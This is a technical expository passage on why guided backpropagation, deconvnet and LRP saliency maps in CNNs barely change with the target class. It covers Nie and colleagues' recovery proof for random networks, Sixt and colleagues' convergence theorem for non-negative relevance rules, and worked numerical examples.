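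Nie and colleagues isolated the effect of pooling in a much simpler network with random weights. It had one convolutional layer with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and three colour channels, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produced the class scores. With the photograph of a tabby cat as input, the guided backpropagation map showed the cat, but the deconvnet and plain gradient maps were noise. They then added a max-pooling layer after the ReLU and changed nothing else. The deconvnet map became recognisable, the guided backpropagation map still showed the cat, and the gradient map was still noise.

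The formula for the deconvnet map explains the change. Let wᵢ be filter i, pⱼ the patch of the image at position j, and Vᵢⱼ the weight that connects the filter's response at that position to the chosen class score. Without pooling, the deconvnet adds the following pattern to the map at position j:

Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼ, 0) · wᵢ

The patch pⱼ does not appear in this formula, so the map is a weighted sum of random filters and would be the same for any photograph. The forward mask in guided backpropagation adds the factor 1(wᵢ · pⱼ > 0), so only filters that respond positively to the patch contribute. With enough of these filters, the random parts average out and leave a pattern that resembles the patch.

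With max-pooling, the deconvnet sends a signal only to the position that had the largest value in each pooling window. The ReLU sets negative responses to zero, so a unit with a negative response can be selected only if no other unit in its window has a positive output. Most selected units are therefore active, and the switches block much of the signal that the missing ReLU mask would have blocked.

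A simple calculation shows how well this substitution works. Suppose a window has four positions and each response is independently positive half the time. All four responses are zero or negative in one window out of 16, so the largest response is positive about 94% of the time. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because neighbouring patches overlap and tend to produce responses of the same sign.

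The substitution works less well in the other direction. On average, two of the four units are active but only one can win, so about half of the active units receive no signal. Nie and colleagues treat winning and being active as nearly equivalent for a suitable window size, which is a loose approximation under these assumptions. But a picture can be recognisable without every active unit contributing, as long as the contributing filters match their patches.

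Nie and colleagues acknowledge that max-pooling selects some inactive units and rejects some active ones. Adding more filters does not remove this error, so in theory a deconvnet with max-pooling never recovers the image perfectly. They suggest this may cause the odd texture in deconvnet pictures, which guided backpropagation pictures lack. The deconvnet also gave a recognisable picture in a VGG-16 with random weights, so its dependence on pooling is not limited to the three-layer network.

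### Whether masks and switches cause class insensitivity

The masks and switches contain much of the photograph and are the same for every class, so they are an obvious candidate for the cause of class insensitivity. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, made this argument about layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. Under the rule they used for most layers, unit i receives the following share of the relevance R of unit j above it:

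xᵢ wᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖ wₖⱼ⁺

Here x is a unit's activation and w⁺ is a connection's weight, with negative weights set to zero. An inactive unit has x = 0, so it receives no relevance. At a max-pooling layer, only the position with the largest value receives relevance. Gu and colleagues argued that the same units and pixels therefore receive relevance for every class, although the amounts may differ slightly. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the maps for the top three classes and for a random mixture of ten classes were almost identical. Gu and colleagues concluded that the masks and switches determine the pattern in the map. They extended this explanation to deconvnets, plain gradients and guided backpropagation in a single sentence.

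The argument shows which pixels can receive relevance, but not how much each one receives. If two active units each connect to a different pixel, one class might send back signals of 5 and 1, and another class signals of 1 and 5. The masks are identical and both pixels are nonzero in both maps, but the brightest pixel differs. Gu and colleagues still need to explain why the amounts differ so little between classes.

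The extension to the other methods is even weaker, because the deconvnet does not apply the forward mask. In both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, the backward ReLU can also pass signals to different units for different classes, even when the masks and switches stay the same.

The plain gradient uses both the masks and the switches, but in Nie and colleagues' tests its pixel values changed much more with the class than those of the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. The deconvnet's maps barely changed even though it doesn't use the masks, so masking alone cannot explain the difference between the methods. Of the three ingredients, only the backward ReLU is used by both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation but not by the plain gradient.

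Masks and switches may still explain why even the plain gradient pictures looked much the same when Mahendran and Vedaldi swapped neurons. They contrast these pictures with activation maximization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to excite a chosen neuron more strongly. The masks and switches then change with the image instead of being fixed by a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi say that this method does not have the same lack of neuron selectivity. The gradient must therefore contain some information about the chosen neuron, even if a single map for a photograph does not show it clearly.

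A useful experiment would remove the max-pooling switches and check whether the maps still barely change with the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi's neuron-swap experiment did not test this, because every method in it used the switches.

Sixt and colleagues rejected Gu and colleagues' explanation in one sentence, writing that class insensitivity is not caused by "missing ReLU masks and Pooling switches". But Gu and colleagues had argued that every class shares the same masks and switches, not that these were missing. Sixt and colleagues may have written "missing" because this LRP rule has no separate masking step. The rule doesn't need one, because multiplying by an activation of zero has the same effect.

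Sixt and colleagues proposed a different cause. At each layer, the LRP rule multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and they proved that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices makes the backward signal converge. Their proof covers the methods that use this rule, which are one form of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. It does not cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, because their backward ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues describe the failure of these two methods as a different kind and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory.

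## A proof that guided backpropagation recovers the image in random networks

At the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, Nie and colleagues presented a proof about networks like the small random one in their pooling experiment. They showed that the guided backpropagation map in such a network is approximately the input image, whichever class the user selects. This fits the experiment, in which guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a cat. A method that displayed the network's weights would have produced noise, because the weights were untrained.

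### The model

The proof starts with the version without max-pooling: one convolutional layer, now with N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. As before, wᵢ is filter i, and Vᵢⱼ connects its response at position j to the target class. The patch at position j is written yⱼ here, and each patch or filter is a list of p values. The class score S is then

S = Σⱼ Σᵢ Vᵢⱼ · max(wᵢ · yⱼ, 0)

Every filter entry and output weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. All classes share the filters, but each class has its own output weights.

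Sending the score back gives a sum of filters at each position, where each filter has an output weight in front of it:

map at position j = Σᵢ (output weight, clipped or not) × (filter i, if it passes)

"Clipped" means that the backward ReLU has replaced negative weights with zero. The three methods fill in the formula differently.

| Method | Output weight | Filters that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vᵢⱼ | those active on the patch |
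| Deconvnet, no pooling | max(Vᵢⱼ, 0) | all |
| Guided backpropagation | max(Vᵢⱼ, 0) | those active on the patch |

The program puts each sum back where its patch came from, adds the overlapping parts and rescales the result for display.

When N is large, a sum over the filters is close to N times the average term. The output weights are independent of the filters, so the average of their product is the product of their averages.

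### Active filters add up to the patch

A filter w is active on a patch y when w · y is positive, which means that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. To find the average active filter, we can rotate the coordinate axes so that one of them lies along y. The distribution of the filters is the same in every direction, so the entries of w along the new axes are still independent normal numbers with standard deviation c.

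Only the entry along y decides whether the filter is active. The other entries are positive as often as negative, so they average zero. The entry along y is positive for every active filter. If inactive filters count as zero, its average is

∫₀^∞ t · e^(−t²/2c²) / (c√(2π)) dt = c/√(2π) ≈ 0.40c

The average over all filters is therefore a vector in the direction of the patch:

average of w · 1(w · y > 0) = c/√(2π) · y/|y|

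Take a patch with two values, y = (3, 4), and let c = 1. The length of y is 5, its direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the average is about (0.24, 0.32). A filter can be active on the patch without resembling it. For example, (1, −0.5) and (−1, 1) are both active because their dot products with y are positive. Averaging many such filters cancels their differences and leaves a vector that points towards y.

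One-bit compressed sensing, which tries to reconstruct a signal from only the signs of random measurements, uses the same averaging. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes a linear estimator that multiplies each measurement vector by its recorded sign and adds up the results. The guided sum is closely related, because 1(w · y > 0) is half of 1 + sign(w · y). The "1" contributes a plain sum of random filters, which averages zero, and the sign contributes the estimator. The survey also considers measurements whose signs flip at random with probability η. This multiplies the expected measurement by 1 − 2η, so a mask with some random errors would still recover the patch, but more faintly.

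### Why clipping the output weights matters

In guided backpropagation, the output weights are clipped, so they average c/√(2π) instead of zero. Multiplying the two averages and adding over N filters gives

guided map at position j ≈ N · c²/(2π) · yⱼ/|yⱼ|

Putting the patches back in place reassembles the photograph. The right-hand side does not depend on the target class, because the output weights for every class come from the same distribution and so have the same positive average.

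Nie and colleagues give the constants in two forms. Their main text uses √(2/π) · c for each, which is the average over positive draws only. Their appendix also uses c/√(2π), which is the average over all draws with negative draws counted as zeros. The second form fits the formula, which sums over all N filters. The difference disappears when the program rescales the map.

The plain gradient uses the same active filters, but its output weights average zero. Each active filter has a positive dot product with the image patch, and its weight is equally likely to add or subtract it, so the patches cancel and the map is noise. A deconvnet without pooling also gives noise, because it doesn't exclude inactive filters, and the filters together average zero. Recovery in this network therefore needs both the forward mask (or max-pooling in its place) and the backward ReLU, which prevents the active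 filters from cancelling.

The claim that the gradient map is pure noise depends on the map's variance as well as its mean, and the appendix appears to get the variance wrong. An inactive filter contributes zero to the sum, but the appendix spreads the inactive half of the probability over the vectors perpendicular to the patch. Those vectors also average to zero, so the mean and the recovery theorem are unaffected, but their squares do not, which changes the variance.

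A symmetry argument gives the correct value. The filters w and −w are equally likely, they have the same products of entries, and exactly one of them is active on a given patch. The second moment of the active filters is therefore half that of all the filters:

average of w wᵀ · 1(w · y > 0) = (c²/2) · I

where I is the identity matrix. The appendix's distribution would give c² · I − (c²/2) · yyᵀ/|y|², which contains the image. For y = (3, 4) and c = 1, the correct second moments are 0.5 for each entry and 0 for their product, while the other formula gives 0.82, 0.68 and −0.24. The extra term would put a trace of the photograph into the gradient's variance, but it seems not to arise. At each position, the gradient map has mean 0 and variance Nc⁴/2 per entry, whatever the patch contains.

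This result supports Nie and colleagues' description of the gradient map as random noise in such a network. The map still depends on the photograph through the masks, and someone who knew all the weights could use the map to work out some of those masks. But a viewer who sees only the map can't recognise the photograph in it.

### Where the class goes

The theorem describes an average over random output weights, whereas a real map uses one fixed set of them for its class. Splitting each clipped weight into its average, m = c/√(2π), and a remainder shows what the class contributes:

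guided map at position j = m · Σᵢ (active filters) + Σᵢ (max(Vᵢⱼ, 0) − m) · (active filters)

The first sum contains the patch and is the same for every class. Its terms have a nonzero average, so it grows like N. The second sum depends on the class, but its terms average zero and partly cancel, so its typical size grows only like √N.

For y = (3, 4) and c = 1, a layer with 256 filters has a shared part that averages (24, 33), while each entry of the class-specific part has a typical size of 6.6. With 25,600 filters, the shared part averages about (2,400, 3,300) and the typical size of a class-specific entry is about 66. Having a hundred times as many filters therefore makes the class-specific part ten times smaller relative to the shared part. The class still affects the map, but rescaling for display hides more of its effect as the number of filters grows.

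The plain gradient has no shared part. In the same example, its class-specific part is typically 0.71√N in size, compared with 0.41√N for guided backpropagation, so the backward ReLU shrinks the class-specific part by only about 40%. The guided maps look alike mainly because the backward ReLU adds a copy of the image to all of them.

Without pooling, a deconvnet's maps for different classes also share a component, but it is a random pattern rather than the image. The clipped weights add this same pattern, a multiple of the sum of all the filters, at every position and for every class. In this model, the cosine similarity between the maps for two classes should be 1/π, or about 0.32, compared with about 0 for the gradient. The backward ReLU therefore makes maps for different classes more alike even when they don't show the image.

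*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets a similar mechanism more favourably. It describes guided backpropagation as a "cascade alignment", in which only the weights of active neurons guide the input information backward, and concludes that the map reflects the information the model uses for its decision. This is true in a broad sense for the random network, where about half the filters are active on any patch, so the scores depend on the whole photograph and the map shows all of it. But the scores for all the classes depend on the same information, so displaying it can't explain why one score is higher than another.

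### Patches come back at equal length

The formula returns only the direction of a patch, y/|y|. The patches (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) produce the same average, although the first is ten times as strong, because the forward mask records only the sign of w · y, and changing the length of y does not change that sign. *One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (2016) states the general limit that all positive multiples of a signal give the same one-bit measurements, so one can hope to recover only its direction.

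Nie and colleagues get from this formula to "the map is approximately x" by assuming that all patches have the same length and ignoring the image's borders. In a real photograph, lengths vary. The average map value at a pixel is then the pixel's own value multiplied by a local factor, the sum of 1/|yⱼ| over all the patches that contain it. Patches with smaller |yⱼ| add more to this sum, so faint textures would come back stronger relative to bold ones, much like an adjustment that evens out local contrast. Edges and shapes would stay in place and a viewer would still recognise the photograph, but the map would recover the pixel values only approximately.

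### How many filters are enough

An average over a finite number of filters has some error. For normally distributed vectors with covariance Σ, *On the estimation of the mean of a random vector* (2016) gives the covariance of the average of n of them as Σ/n. The active filters are not normally distributed, but the covariance of their average shrinks in the same way. Each has a variance of roughly c²/2 in each of p entries, so the typical length of the error, ε, satisfies

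ε² ≈ p · c²/(2N), and therefore N ≈ p · c²/(2ε²)

Nie and colleagues state the same scaling, p/ε² up to other factors, as a bound that holds with high probability. They cite Lugosi and Mendelson's *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (2017), which introduces a new estimator for data with extreme outliers. The backward pass just adds the filters up, but the citation still supports the bound because Lugosi and Mendelson note that similar bounds hold for the ordinary average when the data are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are no more common than in a normal distribution. Random normal filters and filters that the mask has set to zero both meet this condition.

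For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels, p is 27. Nie and colleagues conclude that at most on the order of 1,000 filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1 (the formula above gives 1,350 when c = 1). They take this as evidence that small filters, which result from the local connections in convolutional networks, are a key reason for the clear pictures.

The average being estimated has a length of only 0.40, so an error of 0.1 is a quarter of that length. The network in Nie and colleagues' experiments has 256 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so p is 147. The typical error for one patch is then 0.54, which is larger than the length of the average. They still obtained a recognisable cat, which the bound alone would not lead anyone to expect.

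Overlapping patches can account for this. The network moves its filters two pixels at a time, so most pixels belong to about 12 patches. Each patch returns the same pixel with the same sign, while the noise differs from patch to patch and partly cancels. If the patches have similar lengths and the noise in overlapping patches is nearly independent, the averages above give a simple rule for a typical pixel:

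image part / noise ≈ (1/π) · √(hidden units per input value)

A hidden unit here is one filter's response at one position. The network in the experiment has about 21 hidden units for each input value, which gives a ratio of about 1.5, so the map is noisy but a cat is still easy to recognise. Under the same assumptions, the guided maps for two different classes should have a cosine similarity of about 0.78, rising towards 1 as the number of filters increases.

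A larger filter makes each patch harder to recover, as the bound implies, but it also makes neighbouring patches overlap more. Under the rule, these two effects cancel if the stride does not change with filter size.

### Convolutional and fully connected networks

Nie and colleagues tested the role of local connections by comparing the convolutional network with a fully connected one, in which every hidden unit receives every pixel. They drew both networks' weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, removing extreme values, and used the same 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a tabby cat. In the fully connected network, which had 4,096 hidden units, even guided backpropagation produced noise.

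They then varied the number of filters in the convolutional network and the number of hidden units in the fully connected one. Guided backpropagation pictures improved as either number increased. For the fully connected network, they had to shrink the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels to save computation. Even with 70,000 hidden units, a number they call unrealistic, its picture was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

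The improvement with size in both networks is good evidence for the averaging argument. The comparison between the networks is harder to interpret because they have very different numbers of hidden units. The convolutional network applies its 256 filters at about 12,000 positions, so it has about three million hidden units. The table below applies the rule above to the four cases.

| Network | Image size | Hidden units per input value | Predicted image part / noise |
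|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 256 filters | 224 × 224 | 21 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional, 64 filters | 224 × 224 | 5.3 | 0.73 |
| Fully connected, 4,096 units | 224 × 224 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Fully connected, 70,000 units | 64 × 64 | 5.7 | 0.76 |

The noise from the network with 4,096 hidden units is expected, since the image part is only about a twentieth as strong as the noise. For the last row, the rule predicts about the same noise per pixel as for the convolutional network with 64 filters, yet Nie and colleagues found the convolutional picture better. One likely reason is the size of the image. A cat 224 pixels across remains recognisable under noise that would obscure one 64 pixels across, because the eye can average over more pixels in each part of the animal. The convolutional network also evens out contrast patch by patch, which the fully connected network cannot do because it treats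 the whole photograph as a single patch.

The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of local connections from the effects of image size and of having more hidden units. Local connections do allow a network to have many hidden units with far fewer weights. A convolutional network reuses each filter at every position, so 256 filters need fewer than 38,000 weights, whereas the fully connected layer with 70,000 units needs about 860 million, even for the smaller photograph. On this account, guided backpropagation gives clear pictures in ordinary convolutional networks because those networks have many units connected to each pixel.

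### Deeper random networks

Nie and colleagues extend the theorem to deep classifiers by treating everything above the first ReLU as a single set of output weights. The signal reaching a first-layer unit from above replaces Vᵢⱼ. If these signals are approximately independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the earlier calculation applies and depth makes little difference.

To show that the first-layer signals are approximately normal and independent, Nie and colleagues write the signal at a first-layer unit as a sum over the second-layer units it feeds. Each term is the product of the connecting weight, a mask that is 1 if the second-layer unit is active and 0 if not, and the clipped signal from above. A second-layer unit adds up many inputs, so any one weight has little influence on whether it is active. They therefore treat the weight as independent of the mask and, with a similar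 approximation, of the signal from above. The terms then have mean zero, and a sum of many of them is approximately normal. They also show that the signals at two different units are uncorrelated under these approximations, which for normal variables implies independence.

But the recovery theorem relies on the small dependence that this step ignores. In the first layer, too, each entry of a filter only slightly affects whether the filter is active. Guided backpropagation recovers the image because thousands of these slight effects add up. If Nie and colleagues had made the same approximation in the first layer, they would have concluded that guided backpropagation produces noise.

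When the theorem is applied to the second layer, the input is the first-layer activations, so the guided signal returning from that layer should be biased towards them. A strongly active unit then receives a positive signal on average, rather than zero. If the two layers have equal numbers of units, then by the rule for hidden units per input value, this average is about a third of the random variation for a typical unit. Widening both layers together doesn't reduce that fraction.

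This error in the approximation works in favour of the conclusion. A positive average helps the signals at active units to survive the backward ReLU, and it does so for every class. It may even repair the equal-length problem. If the backward pass weights each active filter by its activation, the average is

average of w · max(w · y, 0) = (c²/2) · y

which is the patch at its own length. The argument for depth is thus less rigorous than the argument for one layer, but a more careful version would probably predict more image recovery and not less.

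The argument for the plain gradient doesn't require this approximation. Flipping the sign of every output weight gives an equally likely random network with the same masks but the opposite gradient map. The maps therefore average to zero at any depth, so no copy of the image can build up in them.

*Why are deep nets reversible* (Arora, Liang and Ma, 2015) had already found that ReLU layers in random networks are approximately reversible. It starts with a hidden layer h, generates an input from it with a reverse pass that uses the same weights, and then recovers h with a forward pass. In the simplest version, without ReLUs, each recovered value is a sum over n input units. Each term includes a squared weight multiplied by the original value. When h is non-negative, these products are never negative, and they add up to about n times the original value. The rest of the sum has random signs and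 adds up to about √(nm), where m is the number of hidden units, so the original value stands out when n is much larger than m.

Arora and colleagues found that ReLUs relax this requirement by removing much of the noise. They proved the result for up to three layers, and their experiments suggested that it holds for more. The result also holds for random networks that are useless as classifiers. Their setting differs from guided backpropagation because they recover a hidden layer instead of a photograph and send back the activation strengths as well as the on-off pattern. But in both cases, terms that agree in sign accumulate while the others cancel, even without training.

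Nie and colleagues tested the extension to deeper networks on a VGG-16 with random weights. Guided backpropagation reproduced the input photograph in fine detail, and they report consistent results for photographs of a dog, a panda, a forest and a mastiff. A ResNet-50 with random weights gave broadly similar maps with an added grid-like texture. They suspect the texture comes from the network's shortcut connections, which their model does not include, and left a proper analysis for later work.

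## Why trained networks also give nearly the same map for every class

The recovery theorem covers networks with independent random weights. Training breaks its assumptions, so Nie and colleagues give a separate, less formal argument for the trained VGG-16. They argue that the convolutional layers discard the same parts of the photograph for every class, and that all units in the first fully connected layer send back nearly the same picture.

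### What training changes

The proof relied on filters that point in every direction equally often, which made the average active filter point towards the patch. Trained filters are not spread out so evenly, and many first-layer filters detect edges. If every filter detected a vertical edge, the active ones would average to a vertical edge, whatever else the patch contained.

The proof also relied on the output weights being independent of the filters. Training adjusts the two together, so a filter's weight for a class depends on what the filter detects. The average of the product of weights and filters is then no longer the product of their averages, and the part of the map shared by all classes is no longer guaranteed to outweigh the part specific to one class.

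These changes should help the plain gradient. Its map was noise in the random network because the signs of the weights were unrelated to the image. Nie and colleagues expect trained weights to favour particular pixels, which would let the gradient highlight the ones relevant to a class, but they do not prove this.

### Filters that discard parts of the image

Nie and colleagues illustrate the effect of training with filters that all lie within a narrow cone of directions. A patch that points away from the whole cone has a negative dot product with every filter, so no ReLU is active on it and guided backpropagation returns zero there. They call the set of such patches a "dead zone". For example, the filters (2, 1) and (1, 2) give −1 and −5 on the patch (1, −3), so the patch is in their dead zone, which covers about 40% of all directions.

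Real first-layer filters match this description only roughly. Edge detectors often come in opposite versions, one for light-to-dark edges and one for dark-to-light, and no patch can have a negative dot product with both. But a patch of even colour produces almost no response from either, because each filter's positive and negative weights cancel. So little signal from a clear sky passes through the first layer, and later layers discard other patches that lack the patterns they detect.

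This is why the recovery is only partial. In the random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, but in the trained one they kept only the patches that passed through the filters. Nie and colleagues traced this loss of detail to the convolutional layers by testing partly trained networks.

They also compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from the pixel itself. On three photographs the results looked very similar at first glance, but the edge detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, while guided backpropagation removed some of the background. Li and colleagues likewise attribute guided backpropagation's poor class sensitivity to its resemblance to an edge detector.

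A blank background therefore doesn't indicate that the network used the object as evidence. According to Nie and colleagues, the lawn behind a dog disappears because it lacks the patterns that the filters detect, and it would disappear for any other target class too.

The filters can explain which patches are able to contribute to a map, but the class could still change how much each patch contributes. A full explanation must therefore also account for the signals that come back from the top of the network.

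### The first dense layer

The convolutional part of VGG-16 outputs 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 values, or 25,088 values in all. Each of the 4,096 units in the first dense layer has a weight for every one of those values. Nie and colleagues picked two of these units at random, numbers 26 and 44, and plotted a histogram of each unit's weights. Both histograms looked like normal distributions with a small spread, and they were very similar.

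From this they infer that any two units in the layer send back almost the same picture. Call this common picture F, and let hₘ be the clipped signal that reaches unit m from the chosen class. The map is then approximately

h₁F + h₂F + … = (h₁ + h₂ + …) · F

The class affects only the sum in brackets, and rescaling the map for display removes that effect. Clipping leaves none of the signals hₘ negative, so they cannot cancel. In the plain gradient, positive and negative signals could cancel most of the picture the units share and leave their small differences visible.

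Similar histograms are much weaker evidence than similar weight vectors, because a histogram shows how many weights have each value but not which connections they belong to. The vectors (3, 1, −2, 0) and (−2, 0, 3, 1) have identical histograms, yet their cosine similarity is −0.86, so units with these weights would send back nearly opposite signals. In a random network, every unit's weights come from the same distribution, yet the weight vectors of two units are almost perpendicular. The histograms therefore show only that the trained layer's units, like those of a random layer, have similarly distributed weights. Comparing the maps of individual units would test the claim directly, preferably for more than two of the 4,096 units.

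The formula also adds up separate pictures, one per unit, but the backward ReLU acts on the units' combined signal. Suppose that two dense units send 3 and −4 to the same unit below. In separate backward passes, they contribute 3 and 0, for a total of 3. In a single pass, the signals add up to −1, which the backward ReLU sets to zero. The formula is accurate if all the units send nearly the same signal, so the whole argument depends on this similarity, which the histograms do not establish.

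Measurements of the maps support the conclusion better. Rebuffi and colleagues made maps at different depths of VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. For guided backpropagation, the rank correlation between the maps for the most and least predicted classes was close to 1 at every layer. The signals for the two classes were therefore spread across the photograph in nearly the same way even in the deepest layers tested, which suggests that much of the difference between classes is lost near the dense layers. But each map has only one value per position, so two classes that sent signals to different channels at the same positions could also produce highly correlated maps.

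### A two-class example

A network small enough to calculate by hand illustrates how clipping can make the maps for two classes alike. Its weights were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The input has two pixels with values (1, 0). The first layer has two units, with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their outputs are 2 and 1. The second layer has three units, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their outputs are 2, 1 and 3. Every ReLU is active, so the forward masks block nothing. The table shows the signals for classes A and B as they pass back to the pixels.

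| Step | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights | (1, −1, 0.5) | (−1, 1, 0.5) |
| Class score | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient signal at the first layer | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| **Plain gradient map** | (2.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| Output weights after clipping | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) |
| Guided signal at the first layer | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| **Guided map** | (3.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 3.5) |

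The gradient maps have a cosine similarity of 0.38, and the guided backpropagation maps have one of 0.95. The deconvnet gives the same maps as guided backpropagation here because every ReLU is active.

The second unit in the second layer counts as evidence against class A, with a weight of −1. Its pattern at the pixels is (1, 2). The gradient subtracts this pattern and guided backpropagation leaves it out, which explains the whole difference between the gradient map, (2.5, 0.5), and the guided backpropagation map, (3.5, 2.5). For class B, clipping removes the first unit's pattern, (2, 1). In both cases, the evidence against one class was evidence for the other, so leaving it out removed much of the difference between the two classes' maps.

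Averaging the two gradient maps gives (1.5, 1.5), and averaging the two guided maps gives (3, 3). Subtracting B from A gives (2, −2) for the gradient and (1, −1) for guided backpropagation. Clipping therefore doubled the part the classes share and halved the difference between them. The class still determines which pixel is brighter, but the contrast between the pixels is much weaker.

Neither guided map looks like the input, whose second pixel is zero. So maps for different classes can become alike without recovering the image, because they leave out the evidence against each class.

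### Products of non-negative matrices

The weights in the first two layers of the example are never negative, which limits how different the guided maps can be. Every guided map is a sum of (2, 1) and (1, 2) with non-negative coefficients, so it lies in the cone between those two directions. Any two maps in that cone have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Gradient maps can fall outside the cone because their coefficients can be negative.

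Adding more layers with the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) would narrow the cone. Its edges are 37 degrees apart with one such layer, 13 degrees with two and 4 degrees with three. With three layers, the lowest possible cosine similarity is 0.997.

Sixt and colleagues use the same geometric picture to explain their theorem about layer-wise relevance propagation. They analyse the z⁺ rule, which Gu and colleagues used for most layers. The rule's matrices have no negative entries, so all possible results at a layer lie in the cone formed by the columns of that layer's matrix. In a presentation of the theorem, Sixt and colleagues draw this cone for six successive layers, and by the sixth it has narrowed almost to a line.

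In algebraic terms, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector:

A₁A₂ ⋯ Aₙ ≈ c γᵀ

Here A₁ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels, c is a fixed pattern over the pixels, and γ has one entry for each position in the starting signal r. Sending r back gives c multiplied by the single number γ · r, so the class can change the brightness of the pattern but not its shape. The z⁺ rule also keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer, so the entries of γ are all equal and the brightness depends only on the total relevance at the start. A class with twice the score gets the same map at twice the brightness.

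This result requires the layers to mix their signals as well as have non-negative entries. The identity matrix has no negative entries, but repeatedly multiplying by it leaves every direction unchanged. If a network had two unconnected groups of units, classes that used different groups would keep different maps. One sufficient condition, once inactive units are left out, is that the layers can be divided into blocks so that the product of each block's matrices has only positive entries, with a fixed bound on the ratio of the largest to the smallest. A single convolutional layer does not meet this condition because each filter covers only a small patch. Several layers together can meet it as their patches grow and overlap, and dense layers mix signals from the whole image.

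The theorem covers methods that use this rule, such as LRP-α1β0 and excitation backpropagation, which are equivalent. LRP-α2β1 also includes some negative contributions, but Sixt and colleagues still class it as insensitive to the deeper layers. LRP-z, a signed version that corresponds to multiplying the gradient by the input, does not converge.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, whose backward passes are nonlinear, and convergence can fail for them, as a small example shows. Suppose the signals for two classes are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the backward step multiplies them by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The results are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which become (1, 0) and (0, 1) after clipping, with a cosine similarity of 0.

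### What repeated clipping usually does

In a wide network with random weights, signals behave differently from those in that small case. Multiplying two signals by the same random weights leaves the angle between them roughly unchanged, while clipping makes the angle smaller. If their cosine similarity is s before a backward ReLU, it becomes

[√(1 − s²) + s · (π − arccos s)] / π

Two unrelated class signals start at s = 0. Applying the formula repeatedly gives these values:

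| Backward ReLUs passed | Expected cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.92 |

The first value is the 1/π found earlier for a deconvnet with a single hidden layer. VGG-16 has 15 ReLUs between the class scores and the pixels, so in a random network of that depth, the deconvnet maps for two unrelated classes should have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. Guided backpropagation maps should be at least as similar, because the forward masks block the same units for both classes, which leaves the angle about the same, and image recovery adds another component that both maps share. The plain gradient does no clipping, so the similarity between its maps stays near 0.

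The same calculation gives a better reason for Nie and colleagues' claim about the dense layer. Signals from two dense units are clipped repeatedly as they pass back through 13 convolutional ReLUs, which brings their maps to a cosine similarity of about 0.91 even though the two units' weights are unrelated.

The calculation applies only to random weights and, like the extension of the recovery theorem to deep networks, treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of the masks and the signals. Training could produce opposing weights, like those in the two-signal case above, that keep the signals for some classes from aligning. We therefore have to measure by experiment how far the signals align in a trained network.

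### Sending random signals back

Sixt and colleagues designed such an experiment, which they call cosine similarity convergence. They run a photograph through the network, then send two random signals back from the output with the same method and calculate the cosine similarity between them at each layer. If the similarity approaches 1, the method returns nearly the same direction whatever signal it started with. They repeat this for many images and pairs of signals and take the median similarity at each layer.

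The test covered VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. The paper's summary lists guided backpropagation and the deconvnet as insensitive, along with the non-negative relevance rules, even though the theorem does not apply to these two methods. It lists the plain gradient, LRP-z and DeepLIFT as sensitive.

A shared blank background raises SSIM but not cosine similarity. The test also shows how the alignment develops from layer to layer, which comparing finished maps cannot show.

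A high cosine similarity between the signals for two classes should be compared with a baseline, because unrelated signals reach 0.32 after one round of clipping and 0.64 if all their entries are made positive. Only values well above these show that the network has made the signals more alike than their signs alone would.

Results for random signals may also not hold for class signals, because training might direct class signals into the few directions that the backward pass keeps apart. A random signal would rarely reveal this, so ruling it out requires comparing real classes. Rebuffi and colleagues did this on VGG-16 and found correlations close to 1.

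### ResNet-50

Nie and colleagues applied all three methods to both a trained and a random ResNet-50, using the photograph of the tabby cat. They got broadly the same results as for VGG-16, apart from the grid-like texture, which they tentatively attributed to the shortcut connections. The network's strides may also contribute. Three of the ResNet-50's shortcuts use 1-by-1 filters that move two positions at a time. In the backward pass, these filters return a signal to only one position in four, which would leave a regular grid. The two explanations overlap, since these strided filters are part of the shortcuts.

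The argument about VGG-16's first dense layer does not apply to ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer. ResNet-50 averages each of its final 2,048 feature maps over 49 positions and calculates the class scores from those averages. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that in networks of this kind, the gradient that reaches the last convolutional layer is the same at every position within each channel. The signal for "tabby" therefore initially varies between channels but not across the photograph.

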